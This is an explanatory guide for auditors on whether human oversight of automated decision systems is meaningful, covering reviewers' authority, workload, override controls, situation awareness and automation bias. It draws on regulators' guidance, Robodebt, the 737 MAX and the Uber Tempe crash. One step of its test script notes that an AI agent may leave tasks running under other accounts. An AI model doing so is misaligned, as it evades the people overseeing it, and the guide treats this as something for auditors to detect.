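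To test a process like this, an auditor therefore has to sample the cases staff were most likely to skip, not just watch how they handle the cases that interest them.

The UK guidance, dated 31 March 2026, was a consultation draft. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO planned a final version for that summer and that a statutory code is unlikely to take effect before 2027. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

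In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" was not enough, and called for tighter protection against the misuse of automated decisions (the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* summarises the report). The committee argued that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

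The committee's recommendations are not law. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*.

### What stops people from using their authority

The legal tests all require authority, but the Dutch regulator, the AP, gives the fullest account of what that means in practice. Its *Meaningful Human Intervention*, published as a consultation version in March 2025, contains questions for the people who design a review and those who carry it out. It is guidance, not a checklist, and sets no pass mark.

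The AP distinguishes between having formal permission to overrule a system and being able to do so in practice. In one of its examples, a manager receives an automated message that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees that the message is about the wrong person, but has never been told how to change anything in the system. In another, reviewers at an intermediary that assesses insurance claims can overrule the software, but their employer has told them not to find for policyholders too often.

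The timing of the review also matters. If the reviewer only checks a complete result from the software, the decision has more or less been made already, and the AP regards such a review as less meaningful. A thorough analysis at that stage can still be meaningful. The reviewer must also be able to consider facts the software did not have, such as a dentist's appointment that explains why a warehouse worker clocked in late.

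The AP says that reviewers should be free to overrule the system without being punished for a mistake, but also that incorrect decisions should have consequences. These fit together only if the organisation treats wrongly overruling the system and wrongly agreeing with it alike. If caseworkers must explain every refusal they wrongly overturn but never one they wrongly confirm, it is safer for them to agree with the software even when it looks wrong.

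### Poland: advisers who could say no

Poland began profiling unemployed people in 2014. An adviser at the local employment office asked each person a set of questions and entered the answers into a computer, which assigned one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could get. Those in the third, whom the system classified as furthest from finding work, could get very little.

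The computer was formally only an aid, and the adviser could change the profile. Advisers did so in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, published in 2015. There is direct evidence of reasons for this low rate other than the accuracy of the profiles. Panoptykon pointed to lack of time, fear of repercussions from superiors and a belief that the computer was objective.

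Research by Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska, which the AP cites, traces some of the fear to the advisers' handbook and training. The handbook stated that the system recorded any change an adviser made. One adviser from the pilot recalled a trainer, who had helped to design the tool, warning staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Staff would have to explain any correction, but not a decision to leave a profile unchanged.

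Recording overrides is normally good practice, and the EDPS recommends it. In Poland, though, the records deterred staff from overriding the system because of what they had heard about how the records were used. An auditor who checked only that the override function existed and that each use was logged would have found nothing wrong.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, holding that rules about what data the offices collected belonged in a statute, not a ministerial regulation. The government abolished the profiling in 2019. The ruling was not based on the low override rate, although that may have been the more serious defect for an unemployed person in the third profile.

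### Robodebt: savings that left no time for review

From 2015, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year, so the scheme averaged them across fortnights. In a hypothetical case, a person earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then earns nothing and claims benefits in the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden earnings throughout the claim.

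Before the Robodebt scheme, compliance officers investigated a limited number of mismatches and could ask employers for payroll records. From 2016 an online system sent recipients requests to confirm or correct the tax office's income figure. If they didn't reply, the system could average that income and raise a debt without an officer examining the case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, considered this removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm.

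According to the commission, officers worked through the cases manually in Robodebt's first phase, in 2015, and applied the same averaging, although many retellings describe the scheme as fully automated from beginning to end. Their involvement did not make the debts any more lawful, because the method was wrong and they had instructions to use it. An auditor who had asked only whether a person handled each case would have passed the first phase and failed the second.

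Financial targets did the most damage to the review. The government had counted the scheme's expected savings in its 2015 budget. Achieving them meant pursuing far more people than officers could investigate by the old method, so recipients had to find the evidence themselves, and some had to look for payslips from several years earlier. A target can displace review in this way even if no officer has a daily quota.

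Some staff objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in early 2017 to warn that the scheme was raising debts people did not owe. She had no power to stop it, and it continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

### How long is 135 seconds?

Workload is the easiest condition for an auditor to check, because it needs only division. Each caseworker in the benefits office has about 200 refusals to review in a month. If a caseworker left them all until the last day, a 7.5-hour shift (27,000 seconds) would allow 135 seconds per case, with no breaks or telephone calls.

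Whether 135 seconds is enough depends on the work. The AP says no single length of time suits every decision, and suggests running the process several times with reviewers to estimate how long they need, with artificial case data if necessary. The timed cases should include some difficult ones, and the auditor should confirm that the reviewers got them right. Otherwise the office could measure how long a careless review takes and adopt that as its standard.

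If a proper review of a refusal takes 12 minutes, the caseworker could finish 37 in a shift, and 200 would take 40 hours, or a little over five shifts. This office has enough staff if it spreads the refusals over the month. An office that received 200 refusals per caseworker every day would need more than five times as many caseworkers, however well it trained them.

The average can also mislead. The caseworker might sign 180 refusals in three hours, at one minute each, and spend the remaining four and a half hours on the other 20. Those 20 would each get a proper review of thirteen and a half minutes, but the average would still be 135 seconds. On the ICO's reading, the 180 would be automated decisions. An auditor should therefore ask for the time spent on every case and look at how the times are distributed.

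Time stamps don't always show how long someone spent on a case. A file may stay open through lunch, and some people read a batch of cases first and sign them all afterwards. Short times are a reason to ask questions, but they don't prove negligence on their own.

The same calculation should include the effort of disagreeing. If confirming a refusal takes one click and overturning it takes a five-minute form, each override takes as long as more than two other cases at 135 seconds each. A caseworker who is behind schedule will notice this, even if nobody has discouraged overrides.

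### Evidence to ask for

Much of the evidence lies outside the system, in personnel files and budgets that a technical audit might never open.

| Ask for | What to check |
|---|---|
| Job descriptions and written delegations of authority | Whether the operator may change a decision or halt the system without first getting a manager's consent |
| Quotas, rotas and the time spent on each case | Whether the time available matches the measured time for a proper review, including on the busiest days |
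| Appraisal criteria and bonus rules | Whether speed or agreement with the system earns a better rating, and whether wrong confirmations count as much as wrong overrides |
| Handbooks and training slides | Whether they discourage corrections, as the Polish trainer did |
| Files on recent disagreements | What happened to the decision, how long it took and what happened to the operator |
| The policy protecting staff who stop the system | Whether it covers an honest false alarm, and whether anyone has ever relied on it |
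| The business case for the system | Whether the promised savings assume a number of refusals, or a cut in staff that would leave no time for review |

An organisation can have all these documents in order and still have staff who would never dare to overrule the software. The auditor needs to interview operators without their managers present, and should pick them from the rota rather than accept a list of volunteers. Temporary staff and people who have recently left are worth including, since they may have seen the same pressure and have different reasons to speak or keep quiet.

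The auditor should ask an operator to describe the last time they thought the system was wrong, what they did and who spoke to them afterwards, because general questions about whether staff feel free to disagree tend to produce polite answers. The auditor can then look up that case in the log. If the operator can't recall one, the auditor can open a recent refusal and ask them to show how they would overturn it. The AP warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm, so the auditor should say at the start that they are examining the organisation and that individual answers will not reach the operator's manager.

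## Can the operator stop or reverse the system before harm is done?

A caseworker who has the authority and the time to disagree still needs a control that works. It must act on whatever would cause the harm and take effect before the harm is done. An auditor can test both by using the control and measuring what happens.

An override is any act by which a person disregards, changes, reverses or stops a system's decision or action. A system may support one of these acts well and another not at all, so the auditor has to test each separately.

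### Four kinds of override

| Act | In the invented benefits office | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard an output | A caseworker ignores a recommended refusal and decides from the file | The full file on the screen, and a process that waits for the caseworker |
| Change an output | A caseworker corrects an income figure and approves the claim | A field the caseworker can edit, permission to save it, and connected software that uses the new value |
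| Reverse an output after it takes effect | A caseworker restores a suspended payment | A record of the earlier state, permission to release money, and a way to correct every system that received the first decision |
| Halt the system | A supervisor stops the fraud software | A stop control within reach, someone on shift who may use it, and a defined state in which the work comes to rest |

Ignoring an output helps only if the decision waits for a person. The office's refusals wait for a caseworker, but a fraud flag stops the payment before a caseworker acts, so ignoring the flag leaves the payment stopped.

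Changes often fail somewhere the operator cannot see. Suppose the caseworker corrects an income figure and the screen confirms it, but a nightly job then reloads the old figure from tax records. The claimant gets a refusal letter while the caseworker believes the matter is settled. Reversing the fraud flag can fail similarly if it has already been sent to the housing department or a debt collector.

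Whether the operator can stop the system depends mostly on permissions. The stop function may require an administrator's account that nobody in the office has, or a call to a software company whose support desk closes in the evening.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in a non-binding guide to Article 14 that the system record both the action it proposed or took and the responsible person's final action. An auditor can compare both entries with what the claimant received to find corrections that did not last.

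### Safe states

A safe state is a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm. For a factory press, switching off the power is usually enough. A car stopped on the hard shoulder is fairly safe, but one stopped in the middle lane of a motorway is a hazard. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the crew must still be able to fly it when one of its functions is switched off.

One of AESIA's worked examples is a smart insulin pump. Shutting down the pump prevents an overdose, but a patient who depends on it can become seriously ill within hours. The pump's safe state would therefore have to include another supply of insulin and a person who knows the pump has stopped.

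In the benefits office, a halt also means that caseworkers must decide every new claim by hand. The office receives about 500 claims per working day. If each claim took 12 minutes, the time assumed earlier for reviewing a refusal, ten caseworkers could decide about 370 a day. The backlog would grow by about 130 claims a day, and some of the people waiting would have no other income. Knowing this, a supervisor will hesitate to stop the software, even with good reason to think it is wrong.

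AESIA says that a system must have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whatever its level of autonomy, and mentions a business continuity plan for restoring the process it supported. The office would need both. It could also ask its supplier for a narrower stop that halts refusals and suspensions but lets approvals continue. The supervisor could use this stop without halting all of the office's work, and caseworkers would have about 100 claims a day to decide, plus the fraud flags.

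### The time test

An override protects someone only if the whole sequence finishes before the harm occurs:

**time to notice + time to understand + time to choose + time to act + time for the system to respond < time to harm**

In a hypothetical example, a person supervises a delivery robot from a control room. A fault turns the robot towards a busy road, which it will reach in 10 seconds. The supervisor needs 4 seconds to notice, 6 to understand what is happening, 3 to choose a response and 2 to find and press the control. The robot takes another 2 seconds to receive the command and stop. It therefore stops after 17 seconds, 7 seconds after entering the road.

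An alarm that cut the noticing time to 1 second would bring the total down to 14 seconds. Adding a single large stop button might cut choosing and acting from 5 seconds to 2, for a total of 11, which is still longer than the 10 seconds before harm. Halving the robot's speed would double the time to harm to 20 seconds, so even the original 17 would be fast enough. The company could also fit a sensor that stops the robot at the kerb automatically.

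Response time must be measured from when the fault occurs. Many demonstrations measure it from the alarm, which leaves out the time before anyone knew about the fault. The auditor should compare the slowest credible response with the shortest credible time to harm, because averages are misleading. If the mean response takes 9 seconds and harm occurs at 10, some responses could still come too late.

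### When there are days instead of seconds

An administrative decision can cause harm before it is reversed, even though nobody has to react in seconds. The office allows itself ten working days to review a suspended payment, and the claimant's rent may fall due before then.

Cases spend most of those ten days waiting in a queue. If a proper review takes an hour, 500 flags a month create about 25 hours of work a day, and refusals take another 20. The office has 75 staff hours a day, so on these figures it could review every suspension within two days and has chosen the ten-day limit itself.

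With slow decisions, the auditor also has to ask which effects can be undone. Restoring the payment with arrears returns the money. The office can refund a late fee if it has the budget and legal power, but it probably cannot restore a lost tenancy. The EDPS makes a similar point about systems that pick out people for arrest and search, since releasing someone after a human check does not undo the arrest. It also matters who has to start the reversal. If the claimant has to appeal first, people who do not understand the letter will stay without money.

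AESIA advises against relying on later reversal in high-risk uses, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to undo. It usually recommends that a person validate each action first. The office could also keep paying until a caseworker has looked at the flag, but this costs money when the flag is right. If the average payment is €800 a month, ten working days of delay cost about €400 per fraudulent case, or €200,000 a month if all 500 flags are correct. A two-day review would cut that maximum to €40,000 and would also help honest claimants.

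### The Boeing 737 MAX: an override that had to work again and again

The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had controls that could counter a faulty automatic system, but both crews lost control of their planes within minutes of take-off. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 and killed 157.

The system was MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled at steep angles to the oncoming air. MCAS took that angle from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. On both flights the sensor on the captain's side gave a false high reading, about 20 degrees above the other sensor's on the Lion Air aircraft and 59 degrees above it on the Ethiopian one. These figures come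 from *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

Pilots could stop or reverse any MCAS input with electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds. On the Lion Air flight, this happened more than 20 times in roughly the last six minutes. The crew countered each input, but only partly for the last few. Although each press of the switch worked, the small shortfalls added up and left the aircraft badly out of trim.

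Boeing had also removed an override that pilots might have used by instinct. Pulling back on the control column normally stops electric nose-down trim on a 737, but it did not while MCAS was operating.

#### Four seconds on paper

The safety case assumed that pilots would recognise a failure within one second and react within three more, according to ThePrint. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and halt MCAS. They landed safely because they kept trimming the nose back up in the meantime. The crew on the next day's flight never worked out what was happening.

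Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the test moved the stabiliser without simulating the failed sensor that might cause the movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, a loud warning of an impending stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The pilots had to work out the cause amid all these warnings, and nobody had told them during training that MCAS existed. Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses were consistent with the regulator's guidance, but the NTSB concluded that they had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once.

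#### A halt that removed the means of reversal

The crew could stop MCAS with two cutout switches between the pilots. These disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor from the automatic system, but also from the pilots' trim switches. The Ethiopian crew appear to have used them when the aircraft was about 1,500 feet above the airfield, and the next MCAS command did not move the stabiliser.

The stabiliser, however, stayed trimmed nose-down. The pilots could now move it only by turning a wheel by hand, and air loads at high speed make that wheel very hard to turn. The flight data were consistent with someone switching the electric trim back on about two and a half minutes later. The crew made two brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds after that, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

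One technique for freeing the wheel was to ease off the control column, crank the wheel while the load was lower, and repeat. AviationPros' *FAA Finalizes its Plan for the Return of Boeing's 737 MAX* reports that two American pilots tried it in a simulator set up like the Ethiopian flight. They recovered but lost 8,000 feet, and neither of the aircraft that crashed had climbed that high.

French investigators put more of the blame on the Ethiopian crew. AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report* quotes them as saying that the pilots used too little electric trim and that the captain did not reduce thrust when the speed became excessive, which made the forces on the column and wheel unmanageable. The criticism may be fair, but by their account the override works only if the crew has already done two other things correctly while alarms are sounding.

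#### What the regulator changed

The US aviation regulator approved a redesign in November 2020. According to FAA (2022), MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and uses neither if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can activate only once each time the angle rises too high, and the pilots' trim switches no longer reset it. Another limit keeps the stabiliser within a range where the pilots can control the aircraft with the column alone.

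The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. The regulator was correcting a design it had approved, but the rule is good for other fields too. If an operator cannot reliably respond in time, the designer has to limit what the system can do before the operator responds.

### Tempe: an alert 0.2 seconds before impact

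In March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had built the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its own software was driving and relied on the person in the driver's seat to deal with emergencies.

The NTSB also investigated this crash and found that Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not predict her path correctly. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

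Uber had programmed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second at that point, because false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary stops. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the driver time to take over. But the software did not alert the driver during that second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

As the EDPS recounts, the driver had been watching a television show on her phone. The investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and they named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber's safety assessment and its supervision of drivers. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

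Both criticisms can be right. The driver was not doing her job, and Uber had removed the safeguards against a driver not paying attention. A check of the car's parts would have found working emergency brakes, so an auditor would have had to check the configuration in use to see that they were switched off.

### How long should a handover take?

The best-known handover rules that set specific times are in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways and similar roads without the driver having to watch constantly.

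When such a car needs the driver to take over, it issues a request and keeps driving. It must strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before beginning the manoeuvre, but it may start at once if there is a severe fault. If the car can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the request early enough to stop before reaching it. The car must also monitor whether the driver is available, for example by checking that they are in the seat with the belt fastened.

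In experiments, ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take back control, but not for all. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, the median time among 26 drivers was about four and a half seconds for those who had been watching the road and six seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds. There was no emergency, so some drivers may have taken their time. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that people took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had a device in their hands.

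These times mostly measure how long someone takes to take the wheel or press a pedal. A driver who has just looked up from a book may do either before understanding the traffic.

The regulation allows for drivers who are slow to take over, because the car can stop without them. The FAA applied the same principle to the stabiliser, and Uber's test car lacked such a safeguard. An automatic stop gives no protection against a hazard that the car fails to detect. The EDPS cites a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not detect a white truck against a bright sky. Software will not issue a takeover request for an obstacle it has not detected. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of the conditions that trigger a handover, and what happens in a dangerous situation that is not on the list.

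### A test script for an auditor

Auditors should use the live configuration to test whether the operator can stop or reverse the system, because it has the real permissions and connections. If the system handles claims, the auditor can enter fictitious claimants into the live system so that nobody loses money. A vehicle should be tested on a closed track and a medical device while disconnected from the patient, but both should run the software version and settings used every day.

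1. **Write down the expected result.** AESIA's list of documents includes the deployer's procedure for human involvement and the provider's description of how to interrupt the system. From these, record what each kind of override should do and how quickly, before anyone tries it.
2. **Check what is switched on.** Compare the safeguards in the documents with the current settings, and ask who can disable them.
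3. **Use the usual staff on a normal shift.** Give the operator the ordinary caseload and no advance notice of the hour. If the system runs at night or at weekends, test it then as well. A demonstration by the project manager shows only that the project manager can do it.
4. **Reproduce the whole failure.** Include the other alerts, calls and cases that would arrive at the same moment, which Boeing's simulator test left out.
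5. **Time it from the fault.** Record when the operator notices, understands, chooses and acts, and when the system responds. Repeat with several operators and compare the slowest with the time to harm.
6. **Try each act, then wait.** Disregard one output, change another and reverse a third. Stay until the system's next automatic cycle has finished, which took five seconds on the 737 MAX and may take until the following morning in an office. Check whether the system has repeated its original action.
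7. **Follow the decision downstream.** Look for payment files already at the bank, letters in the print queue, cases with debt collectors and copies in other departments. An AI agent may also have left tasks running under other accounts.
8. **Halt the system and restart it.** Do this in a planned period with the continuity plan in force, because it affects real claimants. Find out how long staff can carry the work, who may authorise the restart, and whether the restart releases a backlog of suspensions all at once.

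Managers may object that the halt in the last step would be too disruptive. If they cannot name a time when it would be acceptable, the auditor should record that the organisation has no stop control it is prepared to use.

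## What must the operator know at the moment of decision?

A working stop control is little help to an operator who does not understand what is going wrong, as in the Lion Air crash. Sterz and colleagues call this understanding epistemic access. Engineers and psychologists who study pilots and control rooms describe it in more detail and call it situation awareness.

### Situation awareness

In 1995 Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, set out the standard account of what an operator must know. It has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. Each level depends on the one before, because an operator cannot interpret a fact they have not noticed.

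In the invented benefits office, a caseworker opens a recommended refusal and perceives that the claimant declared €400 of income while the tax record shows €1,900. She understands that the €1,900 was a single redundancy payment, so the claim may be valid. She foresees that if she confirms the refusal, the claimant will have no money when the rent is due.

People can reach the first level and get no further. The EDPS gives an example from the Basque Country, where police and judges reportedly received scores for the risk of severe partner violence without enough training to interpret them, and many were unsure what to do with them.

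An auditor can turn the three levels into questions about what the operator sees.

| Level | The screen | The case file | The alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Can the operator see the recommendation and the facts behind it without opening another program? | Does it show which documents are missing or out of date? | Does an urgent alert stand out from routine messages? |
| Understanding | Does the operator know what the score measures? | Does it contain enough to explain why two figures conflict? | Does the alert identify the fault, or only show that there is one? |
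| Foreseeing | Does it show what follows if the operator agrees, disagrees or does nothing? | Does it include dates that matter, such as when the rent is due? | Does it show how much time is left to act? |

An operator can have all of this on the screen and still be confused. Endsley tested pilots by freezing a flight simulation, blanking the displays and asking them what was going on. An auditor can do something similar by asking a caseworker to turn away from the screen halfway through a case. The caseworker should be able to say what the claimant earns, why the software recommended refusal and what will happen after the signature. If most caseworkers cannot answer, the problem is probably the screen or the workload.

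### The context an operator needs

Six pieces of context matter in nearly every case:

- What was the system asked? Software that checked only the income rule has not considered whether the claimant qualifies on grounds of disability.
- Which data did it use, and what did it lack? Each figure needs a source and a date. A missing payslip should not look the same as a payslip for zero.
- Does the case lie within the operating conditions, meaning the purpose, population, setting and inputs for which the provider designed and tested the system? If the provider never tested the software on people with foreign pensions, the caseworker should see a warning on such a claim.
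- How sure is the system, and how often is it right when it is that sure?
- What happens if nobody acts, and when?
- What might a person know that the system cannot see? The claimant may have explained on the telephone that an employer went bankrupt. The caseworker needs somewhere to record this and permission to rely on it.

The EDPS says a system needs safeguards to keep it within its operating limits, even when operators know those limits. It also warns against assuming that a system will hand over an unusual case to a person. Software may calculate high uncertainty and continue anyway because nobody built a way to hand the case over.

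Overseers ask for some of the same things. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists supervised an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know what the system was good and bad at, so they could concentrate on likely errors and borderline grades. The workshops were small and recorded what people wanted, which may differ from what would help them catch more errors.

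### When is a confidence score worth showing?

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of the outputs marked 90%, about 90% should be correct. Formally, P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

To test this, the office could take 200 refusals that the software marked as 90% certain and ask experienced staff to decide them again without seeing the recommendation. If staff agree with only 150, the software is right 75% of the time and overstates its certainty by 15 points.

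Calibration, like accuracy, needs to be checked separately for each group. Suppose staff agree with 180 of the 200, exactly 90%. The software is right about 152 of the 160 claimants who are employees (95%), but only 28 of the 40 who are self-employed (70%). The score passes the overall test, but "90%" misleads a caseworker who sees it beside a self-employed person's claim.

A score can also be calibrated without being useful. If 95% of refusals are correct and the software shows "95%" on every one, the score is calibrated but doesn't help the operator find the other 5%. The auditor should therefore check that wrong refusals tend to have lower scores than correct ones. The same tests apply to a percentage that a language model writes into its answer, since the model generates that figure the same way as the rest of the text.

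### Automation bias

People may give good information too little weight once they have seen the system's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, divides automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. A caseworker who signs a wrong refusal because the software recommended it makes an error of commission. If the software merges the records of two people with the same name without flagging it, and the caseworker doesn't check because there was no warning, that is an error of omission.

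The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons why people accept wrong advice: they overlook signs of an error, or they believe the system's judgement is better than their own. The strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions, so an organisation has some room to reduce it.

#### Two earlier experiments

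*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. They rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The system's suggested ratings were all correct for the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

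| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the percentages are weaker evidence about ordinary clinics. The system was simulated, and its error rate of 12 in 40 was high. The readers also had a suggestion for every image, so the experiment did not measure how they would have done without one.

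An earlier experiment did include unaided decisions. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients with depression, based on short descriptions. Five experts' ratings determined the score for each choice, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Clinicians averaged 0.357 on their own and 0.299 when a simulated system recommended a poor drug.

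Good recommendations helped surprisingly little. With them, clinicians averaged 0.384, which was not significantly different from their unaided score. Clinicians would have averaged 0.667 if they had always followed the system, but those who saw its advice averaged 0.356, the same as without it, because they ignored most of the good advice and followed enough bad advice to do harm.

#### What recent experiments add

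*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on omission. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases with commercial software that marks suspicious areas. The software missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers was 71% without the software and 39% with it.

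Eye-tracking recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on those cases (0.44 against 0.47), which is consistent with readers searching less when the software had marked nothing. But readers did better with the software when it raised false alarms. In another 14 cases it had marked harmless tissue, and readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the software and 21% without.

Taib and colleagues deliberately included many software errors in the test, so the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers. The fall from 71% to 39% therefore applies to the cases the software missed and does not estimate the software's effect on screening as a whole. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers also acknowledged testing one company's product on readers who had little experience of using AI.

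The software may still help across a normal mix of cases. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, which makes the search efficient but could also explain how a radiologist misses a cancer in an area the software left unmarked.

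Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested false alarms on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 of 30 when the software had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. However, only nine readers took part, and Dratsch and colleagues found a large effect even among experts, so an auditor should not accept seniority as proof that an operator will resist automation bias.

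Language models cause the same problem, and their output is more fluent. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

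*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. Doctors could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups, the difference in average scores probably understates the harm done by the three flawed ones.

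Operators can also trust a system too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed wrong advice in 3.9% of cases and the general public did so in 9.0%, but both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. A screen that merely makes caseworkers suspicious could lead them to overturn correct decisions, so an auditor has to check for both kinds of error.

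### Do explanations help?

Providers often respond to concerns about automation bias by adding an explanation to each output. This works only if the explanation makes errors easier to find.

Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians scored lowest when a wrong recommendation came with a short list of the patient's features that had supposedly led to it. In that case the clinicians averaged 0.262, significantly below their unaided 0.357. With wrong advice and no explanation, they scored 0.298, so most of the fall came from the advice, and the explanation may have added only a little.

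*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two effects more clearly. In its experiment, 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a language model that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the model's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
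|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the answer was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. More careful people may also be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which an office cannot assume about every link a language model supplies.

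People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). One contradictory answer included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, put Brazil's share at about half.

In the experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022), people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the system's route drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

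The drawn route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. In the largest maze, which was 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the drawn route, because following a line takes much less effort than solving the maze. The same route written out as "left, up, right" did not help, because it was hard work to check. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw that version.

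Few mistakes in a benefits claim are obvious, but a specific explanation can make them easier to find. "Refused because of income pattern" gives a caseworker nothing to check. If the explanation is "Refused because the payslip of 3 March shows €1,900 and the limit is €1,200", and the payslip is open beside it, the caseworker can see within seconds that the payment was for redundancy. If nobody opens the payslip, a wrong explanation of this kind may be as persuasive as a vague one.

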